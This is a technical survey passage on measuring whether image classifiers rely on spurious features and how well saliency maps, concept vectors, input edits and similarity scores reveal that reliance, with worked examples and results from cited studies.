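A high score against an object mask shows that the explanation highlights what people expect, but the explanation may still be wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to look for the cross. An accurate explanation then highlights the cross, so it scores near zero against a mask of the tumour but high against a mask of the cross.

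Domeniconi and colleagues placed geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books to obtain masks that do show what a network uses. They drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution, so only the shape could reveal the class, and their networks reached about 99% accuracy. Attribution on the background is therefore an error in the explanation. By contrast, a network may not rely on a feature known to be wrong, so a high score on a mask of that feature could reflect either reliance or a fault in the explanation method. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise point out that a viewer cannot tell from an unexpected map whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

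Whether a high or low Dice score is better also depends on what the mask covers. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) trained networks on two versions of FashionMNIST with 4×4 decoy squares added to the images. In one version the square was in a random corner, and in the other its position depended on the class. Some networks were penalized for highlighting the square, and others for failing to highlight the clothing. They then compared the Grad-CAM map for each image with two masks, aiming for a Dice score of 1 on the clothing and 0 on the square.

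| Training | Clothing, random corners | Square, random corners | Clothing, position by class | Square, position by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Feedback on clothing | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Feedback on square | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The clothing scores differ clearly between the networks, but the square scores hardly differ. On the second dataset, the network trained to ignore the square had the same square score as the network without feedback. The small size of the square explains much of this. For a 4×4 square, a map that highlights the whole image has a Dice score of 2 × 16/(784 + 16), or 0.04, and even the uncorrected networks scored only about that high. They may not have relied on the squares much, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to show it. Hagos and colleagues did not measure reliance separately, so their results don't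 show which explanation is correct.

For small wrong features, WR and the ratio of mass share to area share can take a wider range of values. A map that highlights the whole square and 20% of the rest of the image has a WR of 1 but a Dice score of 0.17. WR does not measure highlighting outside the mask, so the previous section recommends adding the share of active pixels there.

WR has the opposite weakness when a network uses only part of the wrong feature. For example, a network can recognise a coloured patch from a short stretch of its edge. If the explanation highlights only that stretch, WR is low, although the network's output may depend entirely on the patch. The pointing game would count a hit if the highest pixel lay in that stretch. But a miss means only that a pixel outside the patch was higher, so a network that relies on both the lesion and the patch could score 0 on the pointing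 game in every image.

An explanation method can seem to detect a wrong feature because it tends to highlight borders or other places where such features usually lie. Trędowicz and colleagues found a positional bias in video explanations. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, assigned the highest relevance to the first of 16 frames in 86.7% of clips from one dataset. If the wrong feature were a title card in the first frame, Layer-CAM would often appear to show that the classifier relied on it, whether or not it did. A fair baseline therefore highlights the wrong feature's usual position without using the model. Pointing at the centre is a strong baseline for objects but useless for squares in corners.

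### Words and concepts

The same formulas work for text if the mask marks tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, instead of pixels. Suppose that a critic's name appears only in positive film reviews in the training data. In a 50-token review, the name takes up two tokens, with attributions of 0.5 and 0.1, and all positive attributions add up to 2.0. The mass share is 0.30, which is 7.5 times the name's share of the tokens. If "wonderful" has the second-highest attribution, 0.4, the top-two share is 1/2 and the pointing game result is a hit. The mean positive attribution per token is 0.04, so both parts of the name are active and WR is 1.

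With such small masks, one token crossing the threshold can change a review's WR from 1 to 1/2. Input gradients also require choosing how to compute one score per token, because a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, each with its own gradient. Taking the length of the gradient vector discards the sign, whereas multiplying each gradient by its input value and adding the products keeps it. These options can rank the tokens differently, much as different rules for combining colour channels can change an image score.

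Some wrong features in text do not belong to any token. For example, a classifier may use the length of a review, the order of two words or the absence of a word. A mask can mark the two words but not their order, and it cannot mark a missing word.

Many visual features present the same difficulty. In skin photographs, redness may spread over the whole image, including the lesion. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) replaces the mask with a set of example images. One collects images that show the concept and others that do not, then records the activations that both sets produce in one layer of the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, *v*, represents the concept. The TCAV score for class *k* is the fraction of that class's images for which a small step in this direction would raise the class score:

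$$
\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k:\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.
$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the layer's activation for image *x*, *h* computes the class score from it, and *X* is the set of images in the class. If a step towards "red skin" raises the malignant score for 80 of 100 malignant images, the TCAV score is 0.8. Like WR, it counts cases regardless of strength, so 80 tiny increases give the same result as 80 large ones.

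The gradients for images of one class often resemble each other, so a direction learned from arbitrary images can also score far from 0.5. Users therefore compare the score with the scores of many such directions. If the example photographs of red skin are also brighter than the others, the direction may represent brightness.

### Comparing region rankings between models

Masks and concepts both require people to specify what the wrong feature looks like, which they cannot do if they cannot see it. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan, and a diagnostic network may use the same cues if one sex has the disease more often in its training data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for such cases that needs a label for each image, such as the patient's sex, but no mask.

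OSCAR compares three models. The test model is the one suspected of relying on a particular attribute. The baseline model learns the same task from data in which that attribute is roughly balanced across the labels, and the attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself. An explanation method produces an attribution map from each model for every test image. OSCAR divides the maps into regions, averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions of each image from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all test images gives one ranking per model.

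If the test model uses cues for the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute model. A simple correlation between the two can mislead, because both models may highlight the middle of a face for unrelated reasons. OSCAR therefore fits a linear regression that predicts each of the two rankings from the baseline ranking, and then correlates what the regressions leave unexplained. This partial correlation can be computed from the three ordinary correlations:

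$$
\rho_{TA\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}},
$$

where *T*, *A* and *B* stand for the test, attribute and baseline models. An invented example with five regions of a face shows the effect. The task is to recognise blond hair, the attribute is gender, and 1 is the most important region.

| Region | Baseline | Attribute | Test | Product of unexplained parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
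| Hair | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Forehead | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.44 |
| Eyes | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Mouth | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Chin | 5 | 2 | 3 | −0.24 |

The test model ranks the hair first, as it should, followed by the mouth and chin, which matter most for gender. Its correlation with the attribute model is only 0.2, because the two models rank the hair differently. Adjusting for the baseline model raises the correlation to 0.61.

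The last column shows how much each region contributes to this figure, and OSCAR displays a scaled version of these contributions as a map. A region can be bright on the map even if the test model doesn't highlight it. The mouth and forehead have the same positive value, the mouth because it ranks higher in importance in both models than the baseline ranking predicts, and the forehead because it ranks lower in both.

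Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the photographs, they trained the test model on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The partial correlation was about 0.96 with one network architecture and 0.85 with another. As they added more people from the two smaller groups, the correlation fell and eventually became negative, while accuracy in the worst-performing group rose. In the X-ray experiment, the correlation fell towards zero.

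This experiment is better evidence than a single high correlation, because the researchers changed the bias in the training data and the measure changed with it. Achara and colleagues also tried a common alternative, which performed worse. They trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the internal features of their hair-colour networks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.982 for the most biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one. Both networks encoded gender, so detecting it in their features did not show how much their answers depended on it.

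They also used the OSCAR maps to weaken the suspect regions inside the network when it classified new images. For one architecture, this raised accuracy in the worst group of photographs from 20.8% to 74.8%, whereas maps with shuffled regions left it at 21.1% on average. On X-rays, that architecture's accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and the other architecture's fell slightly. The maps therefore identified regions that mattered to the network in the photographs, but there is little evidence that they did so in the X-rays.

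OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation as large as the observed one. This treats the regions as independent. But for a standard ResNet50, one of the two architectures, Grad-CAM starts from a 7×7 grid. Enlarging that grid produces a smooth map in which neighbouring regions have similar values. Two unrelated smooth maps can correlate more strongly by chance than two shuffled ones, so the test probably overstates significance.

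The results also depend on the explanation method, as WR does, although Achara and colleagues report similar findings when they apply a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to a vision transformer. The baseline model may use some of the suspect cues too, and adjusting for it would then remove part of the evidence.

Finally, OSCAR requires aligned images, in which a given region always shows the same part of the face or body. It would fail on DecoyMNIST because each corner contains the square in only about a quarter of the images, so a corner's median rank mostly reflects images in which it is empty. A network could rely on the square in every image without any corner standing out in the ranking.

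## Testing reliance by changing the input

Every measure described so far is computed from an explanation, so any errors in the explanation carry over to it. If a saliency map highlights the coloured patch, the network may rely on the patch, or the explanation method may tend to highlight objects with sharp edges. WR can be the same in both cases, and the mass share computed from the same map will not distinguish them either. Changing the patch and comparing the network's outputs before and after can distinguish them, because the comparison uses no explanation method.

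In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted wrong features in training images and used edited images to confirm which networks relied on them. They then examined the explanations, some of which highlighted planted features that the network did not use.

Researchers can test a model's reliance on a wrong feature by adding it to images that lack it, removing it from images that have it, or collecting test images in which it no longer predicts the label.

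### Adding the wrong feature

One starts with images that lack the feature and runs the model on them. Some of these images may already receive the label that the feature accompanies in the training data. They cannot move to that class, so one sets them aside. One then adds the feature to the remaining images, runs the model again and counts how many now receive that label. Adebayo and colleagues call the resulting fraction the spurious score:

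$$
\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(\theta)=\Pr\big[\arg\max f_\theta(x^{+c})=j \;\big|\; \arg\max f_\theta(x)\neq j\big].
$$

Here *x* is an image without the feature *c*, *x*⁺ᶜ is the same image with the feature added, *f* gives the class scores of a model with weights θ, and *j* is the class that the feature accompanies.

Suppose a network classifies 200 lesion photographs without patches as malignant. After someone pastes a patch into each, it classifies 174 of them as benign, so its spurious score is 174/200, or 0.87. A second network changes its classification for only 12 of 200 such images and scores 0.06. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for any planted feature and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all of them and for every class. The second network's score covers only one feature and one class, so it passes just one of the checks needed to call it normal.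 Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Their hand X-rays fall into five age groups, so a normal model has to pass 15 checks, one for each combination of feature and age group.

These cut-offs pick out clear cases for an experiment, and a model can fall between them. A network that scores 0.4 is neither spurious nor normal, but a patch would still change four in ten of its malignant diagnoses. The skin-lesion network of Nauta and colleagues probably also falls between the cut-offs. Pasted patches cut its sensitivity by about 78%. If the figures before and after come from comparable images and no image changed from benign to malignant, then about 78% of the detected cancers became benign, which is below the cut-off of 0.85. With 200 images, sampling error gives a score of 0.87 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.91, so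 even the first network in the example may fall below that cut-off.

The score counts only changed answers and ignores shifts in probability that leave the answer the same. If a patch raised the probability of "benign" from 0.05 to 0.45 in every image, the spurious score would be 0 despite this large effect. Reporting the average change in probability as well would reveal the effect.

Some images may also switch because the edit disturbs the image, rather than because of the feature. A useful control is to paste in an object of the same size that accompanies neither class, such as a patch in a colour that never occurs in the training data. If 150 of the 200 images switch with this object too, most of the 174 switches are weak evidence that the model relies on the coloured patch in particular.

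### Removing the wrong feature

The opposite test is to remove the feature. One takes images that contain the feature and that the model assigns to the associated class, replaces the feature with something neutral, and counts how many images the model then assigns to a different class.

The two tests can disagree. When Nauta and colleagues covered the patches in benign photographs, the network still classified most of them correctly, which alone would suggest modest reliance. But when they added patches to malignant photographs, most of the answers changed. Both results would make sense if a patch is enough to make the network answer "benign" but is seldom necessary, because most benign lesions also look benign. Running only the removal test would therefore have underestimated the danger to a patient with a melanoma beside a patch.

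### Test sets in which the feature does not predict the label

The third test changes which images are in the test set without editing the images themselves. The evaluator labels each image by whether it contains the wrong feature, then groups the images by class and by whether the feature is present, so two classes give four groups. A balanced test set has the same number of images from every group, while an inverted one draws mostly from the combinations that were rare in training. If the feature matches the label in 95% of training images, a model that uses only the feature will be right 95% of the time on similar images, 50% on a balanced set and 5% on an inverted one.

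Delzer and Bender compared a network's accuracy on validation images that had the same bias as the training images with its accuracy on balanced test images. One of their datasets contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The images come from two hospitals and differ in colour between them. In training, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. The network's accuracy was 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on the balanced test images. On synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square determined the class and background brightness was the wrong feature, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 51.1%.

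For the synthetic pictures, the reported average group accuracy (the mean of the four groups' accuracies) was 51.1%, and the worst group accuracy (the lowest of the four) was 1.8%. An average near 50% could come from random guessing in every group, but the worst group accuracy shows that the network was almost always wrong where the background brightness contradicted the label.

Testing on a balanced set does not always reveal a model's reliance on the wrong feature. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on data in which the wrong feature matched the label in 95% of images, then tested them on each dataset's standard test images, on a balanced set and on an inverted set. The table gives the results for ordinary training as AUROC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive image above a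 random negative one (50 for guessing).

| Task | Wrong feature | Standard | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Thickness of the strokes | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| Fluid around the lungs (chest X-ray) | Patient's sex | 79 | 79 | 46 |
| Deposits under the retina (eye scan) | Artificial image filter | 99 | 92 | 74 |

The chest X-ray network scored 79 on both the standard and the balanced images, and only the inverted set revealed that it relied on the patient's sex. Müller and Berens suggest that the network was less sensitive to sex under the standard test conditions. Another likely reason is that they created the strong correlation by selecting training images, so the standard test images did not share it. Sex would then predict little in either the standard or the balanced set, which makes comparing the two uninformative. Delzer and Bender avoided this problem by comparing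 against validation images that had the same bias as the training data.

An inverted set is sensitive to reliance on the wrong feature because the wrong and right features suggest different answers in nearly every image. For the same reason, its results poorly predict how the model would perform in a hospital. Selecting images by group can also change other things. If the men with fluid around the lungs are older than the women, a test set with more of these men will also have older patients. Matching the groups on age and disease reduces this problem but leaves fewer images to test on.

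### Deletion, insertion and region-removal curves

Other tests also change the input, but they check whether the attribution map has found the pixels that matter to the model. A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the explained class after each step. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. An insertion test starts from an uninformative image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Iterative removal of features (IROF) removes whole regions, ranked by their mean attribution, and researchers report it so that higher values are better.

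In these tests the map's own ranking determines the edits, whereas in the tests above a person chooses the feature. They therefore assess whether the explanation is faithful, not whether the model relies on something wrong. Suppose an image is divided into four regions, one of which is the patch, and a network gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 when the patch is visible and 0.5 when it is not, whatever else is in the picture. If the map ranks the patch first, the probabilities during deletion are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the area under the curve is 0.55. If it ranks the patch last, they are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the area is 0.85. The network relies on the patch equally in both cases, but the map that ranks the patch first gets the lower, and therefore better, score. A network that relied just as much on the lesion would also score 0.55 if its map ranked the lesion first.

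These measures can rank the same models differently. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scan images. One had ordinary training, and the other had an extra objective that made its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The consistent version scored better on insertion (0.78 against 0.73), the ordinary version scored better on deletion (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and both scored 0.57 on IROF. The differences are no larger than the variation between the five data splits, so they may be noise. If they are, none of the three measures supports a claim that either version has more faithful maps.

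Akter and colleagues stress that such results depend on the starting image, the values that replace deleted pixels, the division into regions and the order of removal. In their results, the ordinary network had an insertion area of 0.96 and a deletion area of 0.69 for meningioma, a type of tumour, so the probability of meningioma stayed high even when much of the image was missing. For pituitary tumours the areas were 0.43 and 0.07. A plausible explanation is that the network tends to predict meningioma when given a nearly empty image. If so, meningioma would score well on insertion and badly on deletion however good its maps were, and a different fill-in value could change both scores.

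### How edits can mislead

The fill-in value matters just as much when a person chooses what to remove. In DecoyMNIST, painting the corner square black makes it match the background, but black is also closer to the shade for 9 than to any other digit's shade. The network never saw an image without a square during training, so it might treat the blank corner as evidence for a 9. Repeating the test with several fill-in values shows whether the result depends on this choice.

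A crude edit also produces an image unlike any in the training data, and the model's response to it may be unrelated to the missing feature. Suppose the predicted class changes for 60 of 200 photographs when a grey rectangle covers the patch, but for 50 when the same rectangle covers ordinary skin. The patch then accounts for perhaps ten of the changes. Adebayo and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they added features, because their spurious networks had been trained on images with the same tags, stripes and blur. But a patch pasted from one skin photograph into another may differ from its surroundings in lighting or sharpness.

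Removal tests can also fail because a second wrong feature takes the place of the first. For example, a network might answer "benign" whenever a photograph contains a patch or a ruler. In 100 photographs that contain both, removing either object alone changes no answers, so separate tests would wrongly suggest that the network relies on neither. Removing both changes all 100 answers. Suspected features therefore have to be tested in combination as well as alone. Adding the patch to images that contain neither object would also reveal the problem. A test set in which only patches are balanced across the labels might not reveal it if rulers still predict the label. A network retrained to ignore patches can also start to use rulers instead.

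Experiments seldom cover two wrong features that can stand in for each other. Delzer and Bender consider one wrong feature at a time. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes tests with noise or small squares in skin photographs and chest X-rays, including some with two wrong features at once. In those, each feature accompanied a different class, so neither could stand in for the other.

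### Editing images with generative models

A patient's sex and the type of scanner affect the whole image, so they can't be removed by cutting out a patch. Recent work uses generative models to change such properties. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a model that encodes an X-ray as hidden variables. To show what the image would look like from another scanner, the model keeps those variables, replaces the scanner label and decodes the result. The patient's anatomy should stay largely the same.

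This work is unusually useful because the team compared the edited images with real ones. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, then measured how performance changed on edited images and on real images from the other manufacturer, matched for age and disease. Across the trained classifiers, the change on edited images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real ones. The best of five simple edits, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of 0.30. For mammograms, the team's edits had a lower correlation of 0.69. The edits predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size.

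This is evidence that the edits are realistic, but it doesn't measure reliance on a wrong feature, because each classifier was trained on images from one manufacturer and the scanner could not have predicted the label. To test for reliance, one would apply the same edits to a classifier whose training data linked scanner and disease, and count how many of its answers change, as in the spurious score.

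Generative edits can also change more than they should. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to add a chosen disease to normal chest X-rays. All four existing classifiers they tested changed their predictions for other diseases too, and they concluded that the classifiers probably use one disease as a shortcut to another. Two radiology readers had checked 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. But for most of the added diseases other than an enlarged heart, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images. A classifier that reports an enlarged heart in such an image is right, so its predictions should be compared with the readers' findings on the edited images, as Cooke and colleagues did for their own retrained classifier. The readers did not rate unedited X-rays, so the 93%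 has no baseline, and the edits may include changes too subtle for people to see.

Newer editors are designed to limit such side effects. The editor in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on or off and confines the changes to the most relevant regions. It finds those regions with gradients, which many saliency maps also use, so a test with this editor is not fully independent of those maps. A simple control for any editor is to have it reconstruct each image without a requested change and count how many predictions switch.

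### When a score from explanations is still needed

All of these tests need data that may not exist. In the ISIC photographs that Nauta and colleagues used, no malignant image had a patch, so nobody could build a balanced test set without editing images. WR needs only the benign images with patches, of which there were thousands. Some groups may also have too few images. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in the smallest groups of some datasets, so accuracy on those groups could only be 0, 50 or 100%. In a real collection of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, where size was the wrong feature for judging maturity, the smallest group had 24 images left for validation and testing together. WR would not have helped there, because a mask cannot mark size.

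Editing the input may also be impossible. A ruler or a hair that crosses a lesion hides part of it, so removing it means inventing what is underneath. A saliency map doesn't require editing the image, so one can compute WR for the ruler without knowing what it covers.

The other reason to use explanations is to find what the model relies on. If accuracy drops on a balanced set from two hospitals, the model relies on something that differs between them, which could be a tag, the resolution or the patients. If that feature occupies a particular place in the image, a heatmap may highlight it. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to photographs of celebrities and made it bolder in most pictures of people who were smiling. The watermark stood out in heatmaps of a classifier trained to recognise smiles.

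They also describe a way to search for causes by editing photographs. A generative model makes a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's output, and a person inspects the result. One edit changed the output from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder and leaving the mouth unchanged. The person did not have to suspect the watermark beforehand. After finding it this way, someone can add it to other photographs and count how often it changes the output.

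## When explanations miss a wrong feature or raise a false alarm

Changing the input shows whether a model relies on a wrong feature, so it can be used to check saliency maps. A map can miss a feature the model relies on, or raise a false alarm by highlighting one the model ignores. Both errors occur even in models small enough to work through by hand.

### Saturation

Let *c* be the strength of a wrong feature, such as the colour intensity of a patch, and suppose that a model's output is

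$$
f(c)=1-\max(0,\,1-c).
$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *c* rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *c* = 2 the gradient is 0, because a slightly paler patch would give the same output. But removing the patch lowers the output from 1 to 0. Input gradients give the patch a score of 0 even though the output depends entirely on it, a problem known as saturation.

Multiplying the gradient by the input value, a common variant, also gives 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly gives an attribution of 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, which is then multiplied by 2. With a baseline of *c* = 1, which represents a paler patch, the attribution is 0 again.

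The effect on WR depends on where the saturation occurs. The last step of a classifier turns class scores into probabilities, and its curve flattens near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, the gradients at a probability of 0.999 are about 250 times smaller than at 0.5. They shrink by the same factor at every pixel, so dividing each map by its own maximum undoes the effect. If all maps are divided by a common maximum instead, the images with the most confident predictions get the lowest scores, even though the wrong feature may cause that confidence.

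Saturation inside the network does more harm because it affects some features and not others. Suppose a lesion of strength *l* adds 0.1*l* to the output above. At *c* = 2 and *l* = 1, removing the patch lowers the output by 1 and removing the lesion lowers it by 0.1. The gradients are 0 for the patch and 0.1 for the lesion. After scaling, the values are 0 for the patch and 1 for the lesion, so WR is 0 even though the model relies mostly on the patch.

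### Features that help without predicting the label

False alarms are harder to define. Suppose a model must recover a target *s* from two inputs, *x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *d* is a disturbance unrelated to *s*. The second input contains no information about the target, but the best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *s* exactly. With *s* = 1 and *d* = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and gradient times input gives 3 and −2, so the second input has 40% of the absolute attribution.

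WR clips negative values, so *x*₂ would get no attribution. But if *d* is −2, the inputs are −1 and −2, the products are −1 and 2, and *x*₂ gets all of the positive attribution. Pixel values can be negative because developers often subtract the average brightness before training. So WR can be 0 for one image and 1 for another, even with the same model and feature.

Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model uses age to adjust for the patient's normal level. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object hiding part of the target could act as suppressors in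 images.

A colour calibration patch could also raise a false alarm. If patches appeared equally often with benign and malignant lesions, they would not predict the diagnosis, but their apparent colour would reveal the lighting. A network could use that to correct the colour of the lesion, and its maps would highlight the patch. In the ISIC photographs, patches do predict the label, so colour correction alone cannot explain a high score there.

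Whether a highlighted suppressor is a false alarm depends on what one wants to know. Changing only *x*₂ from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 3, so the model relies on *x*₂ in that sense, and the map is correct. But if the lighting itself changes, *d* changes in both inputs and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples make it unclear what "using a feature" means. They propose that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the target.

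Most popular methods fail this requirement. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the attributions for a two-feature problem in which only the first feature is informative and the two share correlated noise. The best linear model gives the features weights in the ratio

$$
w_1:w_2 = 1:-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},
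$$

where *c* is now the correlation of the noise and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are its standard deviations. In one of their illustrations, *c* is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5. The ratio is then 1 : −1.01, so the uninformative feature has the slightly larger weight. Input gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients all credit it. So does SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over many combinations of known and unknown features.

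A deletion test measures whether a map is faithful to the model, and a map would score higher on it for highlighting the suppressor. Under the formulas of Wilming and colleagues, with the same values, removing the informative feature raises the squared error by 1.02 and removing the suppressor raises it by 0.25. That scoring is reasonable if the map is meant to describe the model's function, but misleading if the reader wants to know which features carry information about the label.

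Methods that avoid the problem use the data as well as the model. The pattern method computes the covariance between each input and the model's output over many examples. In the model *x*₁ − *x*₂, the output is *s*, so the covariance is the variance of *s* for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues point to two extensions for non-linear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which meet the paper's requirement under specified conditions.

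The mathematical results concern a linear problem with a suppressor that carries no information about the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) adds experiments in which many popular methods performed poorly, but these also used linear data. In real images, a suppressor will often be somewhat associated with the label, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is then unclear how much importance the suppressor should receive.

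Still, because of this argument, it is worth quickly comparing how often the marked feature appears with each label in the training data before interpreting a high WR. If it appears with all labels equally often, the network may be using it to interpret other features. Retraining the network to ignore it could then make the predictions worse. Without *x*₂, the model in the example would have only *x*₁ and its disturbance.

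### Maps from networks with and without a planted feature

In 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in image networks. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare saliency maps from networks that did and did not rely on the planted tag, stripes or blur. SSIM measures how alike two images look and equals 1 if they are identical. An ideal map for a network that relies on the planted feature highlights that feature and nothing else.

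| Measure | Maps compared | Desired score |
|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Relying network on images with the feature; ideal map | High |
| CCM (cause for concern) | Relying and normal networks, both on images without the feature | Low |
| FAM (false alarm) | Relying and normal networks, both on images with the feature | Low |
| FAM-GT (false alarm against ground truth) | Normal network on images with the feature; ideal map for the relying network | Low |

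The next table gives K-SSD followed by FAM-GT for the hospital tag. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients over noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels.

| Method | Bone age (hand X-rays) | Arthritis (knee X-rays) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
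| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Maps from networks that relied on the tag resembled the ideal map only slightly more than maps from networks that did not use it. Their K-SSD scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 with reliance and from 0.41 to 0.81 without it. Averaged over the 12 combinations of method and task, the scores were 0.68 and 0.60. The paper treats 0.5–0.7 as moderate similarity and more than 0.75 as high, so both averages count as moderate. For input gradients on dog breeds, the maps resembled the tag more closely when the network ignored it.

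Guided Backpropagation would rank first on K-SSD in every task, but it also has the highest FAM-GT in every one. On hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients separates the two kinds of network slightly better (0.67 against 0.46), although its K-SSD is much lower.

All four methods failed on the blurred background. K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.35, even though the networks verifiably relied on the blur, probably because gradient-based maps tend to highlight edges, which blurring removes. However, one table in the paper's appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for a network that relied on blur, under an abbreviation that appears to mean the same comparison as K-SSD. The paper does not explain the difference, so the failure on blur needs replication.

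CCM is meant to show whether someone who has only tag-free images would notice a problem. For the tag, it was 0.32–0.42 with three of the methods and 0.64–0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. The lower scores mean that the two networks' maps differed considerably, but this may not help the viewer, because any two networks trained from different random starting weights may have different maps. The natural baseline would be the similarity between the maps of two normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues do not report this, although they trained five networks of each kind.

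TCAV, the concept-based method described earlier, did better in one respect. It identified reliance on the tag and the stripes without raising false alarms for the normal networks, but it also missed the blur.

These results do not translate directly into WR scores. SSIM compares whole maps, while WR covers only the masked area. This experiment also used the absolute values of input gradients, whereas WR discards negative values. The need for a comparison with a network that ignores the feature still applies to WR.

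### What the similarity scores leave out

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They made three kinds of artificial heatmap for a task with hearts, ovals and a planted stripe. The ideal heatmaps highlighted the stripe for a network that relied on it and the shape for one that didn't. The noisy heatmaps were the ideal ones with noise added, and the random heatmaps were pure noise.

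| Heatmaps | K-SSD | FAM | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

K-SSD barely separates perfect explanations from worthless ones. FAM is close to 1 for the ideal heatmaps, although they highlight different objects in the two networks. But Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM below 0.001 for two random images, so a K-SSD of 0.65 may have meant much more in their setup than in this one. The difference probably comes from how each team scaled the maps. SSIM includes small constants to prevent division by zero, and these push the result towards 1 when all the values in both maps are tiny. An SSIM score therefore needs a random baseline computed with the same code, as WR does.

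The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human viewer with a classifier. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on a planted feature and 100 clean ones. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

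For Integrated Gradients on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, accuracy was 80% with a planted square, 83% with a stripe and 72% with noise over the whole image. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered coloured objects, it was at least 98.7% for all three. The heatmaps therefore contain more information about reliance than the results of Adebayo and colleagues suggest.

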